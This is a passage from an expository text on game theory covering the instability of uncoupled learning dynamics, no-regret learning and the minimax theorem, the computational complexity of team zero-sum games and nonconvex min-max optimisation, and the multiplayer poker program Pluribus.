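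Player 1's speed is therefore zero whenever player 2's probability of Head is 1/2. Near the equilibrium, it is roughly proportional to the distance of that probability from 1/2. The same holds for the others. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the three players' distances from 1/2, they change at the rates

d₁′ = c₁d₂, d₂′ = c₂d₃, d₃′ = c₃d₁

for some constants c₁, c₂ and c₃, which Hart and Mas-Colell's regularity conditions prevent from being zero. A deviation proportional to e^(λt) satisfies these equations if λ³ = c₁c₂c₃. At least one of the three cube roots of a nonzero number has a positive real part, so some small deviations always grow.

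The result does not rule out other kinds of rules. In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled players can reach approximate equilibria if they remember enough past rounds and experiment at random, a process closer to trial and error than to steady improvement.

Jason Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues dropped the condition that players ignore one another's payoffs. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (2023), they allow any continuous rule that turns the current mixed strategies into the next ones, and prove that for some games no such rule converges to equilibrium from every starting point. The obstacle is the shape of the set of equilibria. In their example, the equilibria form a closed loop, while the set of all mixed-strategy profiles has no hole. A rule that drew every starting point to the loop would continuously shrink a space without a hole to one with a hole,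 which is impossible. This obstacle can't arise in a two-player zero-sum game because the equilibria form a convex set.

Their example depends on coincidental ties between payoffs. Milionis and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for games without such ties, under assumptions about computational complexity. They also prove, without the conjecture, that for a set of games that is not negligibly small, no rule converges to the approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a certain small amount by switching strategy alone.

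### Playing without regret

A player's average regret is how much more per round she would have earned by playing the best single pure strategy throughout. Several simple rules push it towards zero whatever the opponents do. One rule gives every pure strategy a weight, multiplies each weight after every round by a factor that increases with that strategy's payoff, and plays each strategy with a probability proportional to its weight. With n strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average regret after T rounds is at most √(ln n/(2T)) if the factors are chosen well. For 100 strategies and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.015.

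Von Neumann's theorem also follows from the existence of such rules. Suppose both players in a zero-sum game have an average regret of at most ε, and the row player has earned w per round on average. No row would have earned her more than w + ε against the column player's average strategy, so her minimax value is at most w + ε. No column would have held her average strategy below w − ε, so her maximin value is at least w − ε. The two values therefore differ by at most 2ε, and since ε can be as small as we like, they are equal.

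If only the row player uses the rule, and the column player answers each of her mixtures with a best pure reply, his T replies form a list of pure strategies. Choosing uniformly at random from this list holds her expected payoff to at most √(ln n/(2T)) above the value. This bound equals ε when T = (ln n)/(2ε²), which is the length of the lists in the search for the minimax value.

In other games, the long-run frequencies of no-regret players' joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would do better on average by always playing one fixed action. In Shapley's game, one such equilibrium gives probability 1/6 to each of the six outcomes in the cycle, and each player averages 1/2, more than the 1/3 from the Nash equilibrium. Even in zero-sum games, the convergence result applies only to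 averages over time, and the players' current mixtures may keep circling, as they do in matching pennies.

### Teams and min-max problems without convexity

Two-player zero-sum games are easy to solve and two-player games in general are not, which leaves zero-sum games between two teams. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, complete the picture:

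| Teams | Finding an equilibrium | Allowed gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time | None |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | An inverse power of the input size |

CLS contains the problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. Problems in PLS can be solved by improving a score step by step until no further improvement is possible. When a team faces one adversary, the payoff that the team's current strategies guarantee is such a score. Finding an equilibrium of this game is still easier than finding the best one for the team, the team-maxmin equilibrium, which is NP-hard to find.

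Finding an equilibrium in a game between two teams of two players is as hard as in games in general. This holds even if each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from two-player games, in which teammates share interests and opponents have opposed ones. Anagnostides and colleagues think this explains an earlier finding that some natural learning algorithms fail to converge in two-against-two games. They leave open how hard it is to find an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a fixed amount by switching strategies.

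A shared signal removes these difficulties when the payoff table is part of the input, but in card games a team's members may also hold different private information. Such a team resembles a single player who forgets what she has seen. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) reports that finding a forgetful player's best strategy to within a fixed error is NP-hard, even without an opponent.

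The team results build on work about functions f(x, y) that one player tries to maximise by choosing x and the other tries to minimise by choosing y, without the convexity that von Neumann's condition (K) requires. Such a function may have no saddle point, so researchers look for a point where neither player can improve by following the slope of f. Climbing the slope finds such a point efficiently when there is only a maximising player, but when two opposed players climb and descend simultaneously, they may go round in circles, as with the matching pennies payoff (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

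In 2021 Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved that the problem is PPAD-hard when the choice of x limits which y can be chosen. Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in 2026 that it remains PPAD-hard when each player may choose any point in a cube. Hardness proofs for ordinary games often make one player imitate another, but here the players' interests are opposed, so whenever one gains by imitating, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore let the construction fail in some places, but designed it so that any failure would yield a solution to another PPAD-hard problem.

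*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) considers algorithms that can only query the value and slope of f at chosen points. It proves that the number of queries they need grows exponentially with the number of variables or with 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. The proof does not rely on unproved assumptions. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) shows that the problem is hard even with two variables. Searching a fine grid would quickly give a rough answer in that case, so the difficulty is in finding a very precise one.

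### Poker with more than two players

Poker programs for two players aim for an optimal strategy, which never loses on average if the players take turns in each position. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Pluribus, described in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019), beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself and reducing its regret, a method guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. Brown and Sandholm point out that an equilibrium strategy may lose against several opponents, and that players who each compute an equilibrium separately may not end up in one. In their example, several people choose places on a ring, each wanting to be as far as possible from the others. Any equally spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but people who follow different arrangements may end up side by side. Brown and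 Sandholm therefore judged Pluribus by its results against people. For games that treat all players alike, Ge and colleagues (2024) propose a more modest goal, an equal share of the total payoff. If all the opponents use the same strategy, copying it brings an equal share by symmetry, so a player with no regret gets at least about that much, provided that the opponents change their common strategy slowly. If the opponents use different strategies, an equal share may be out of reach, as in odd man out, where two opponents with a shared coin can make the third player lose.
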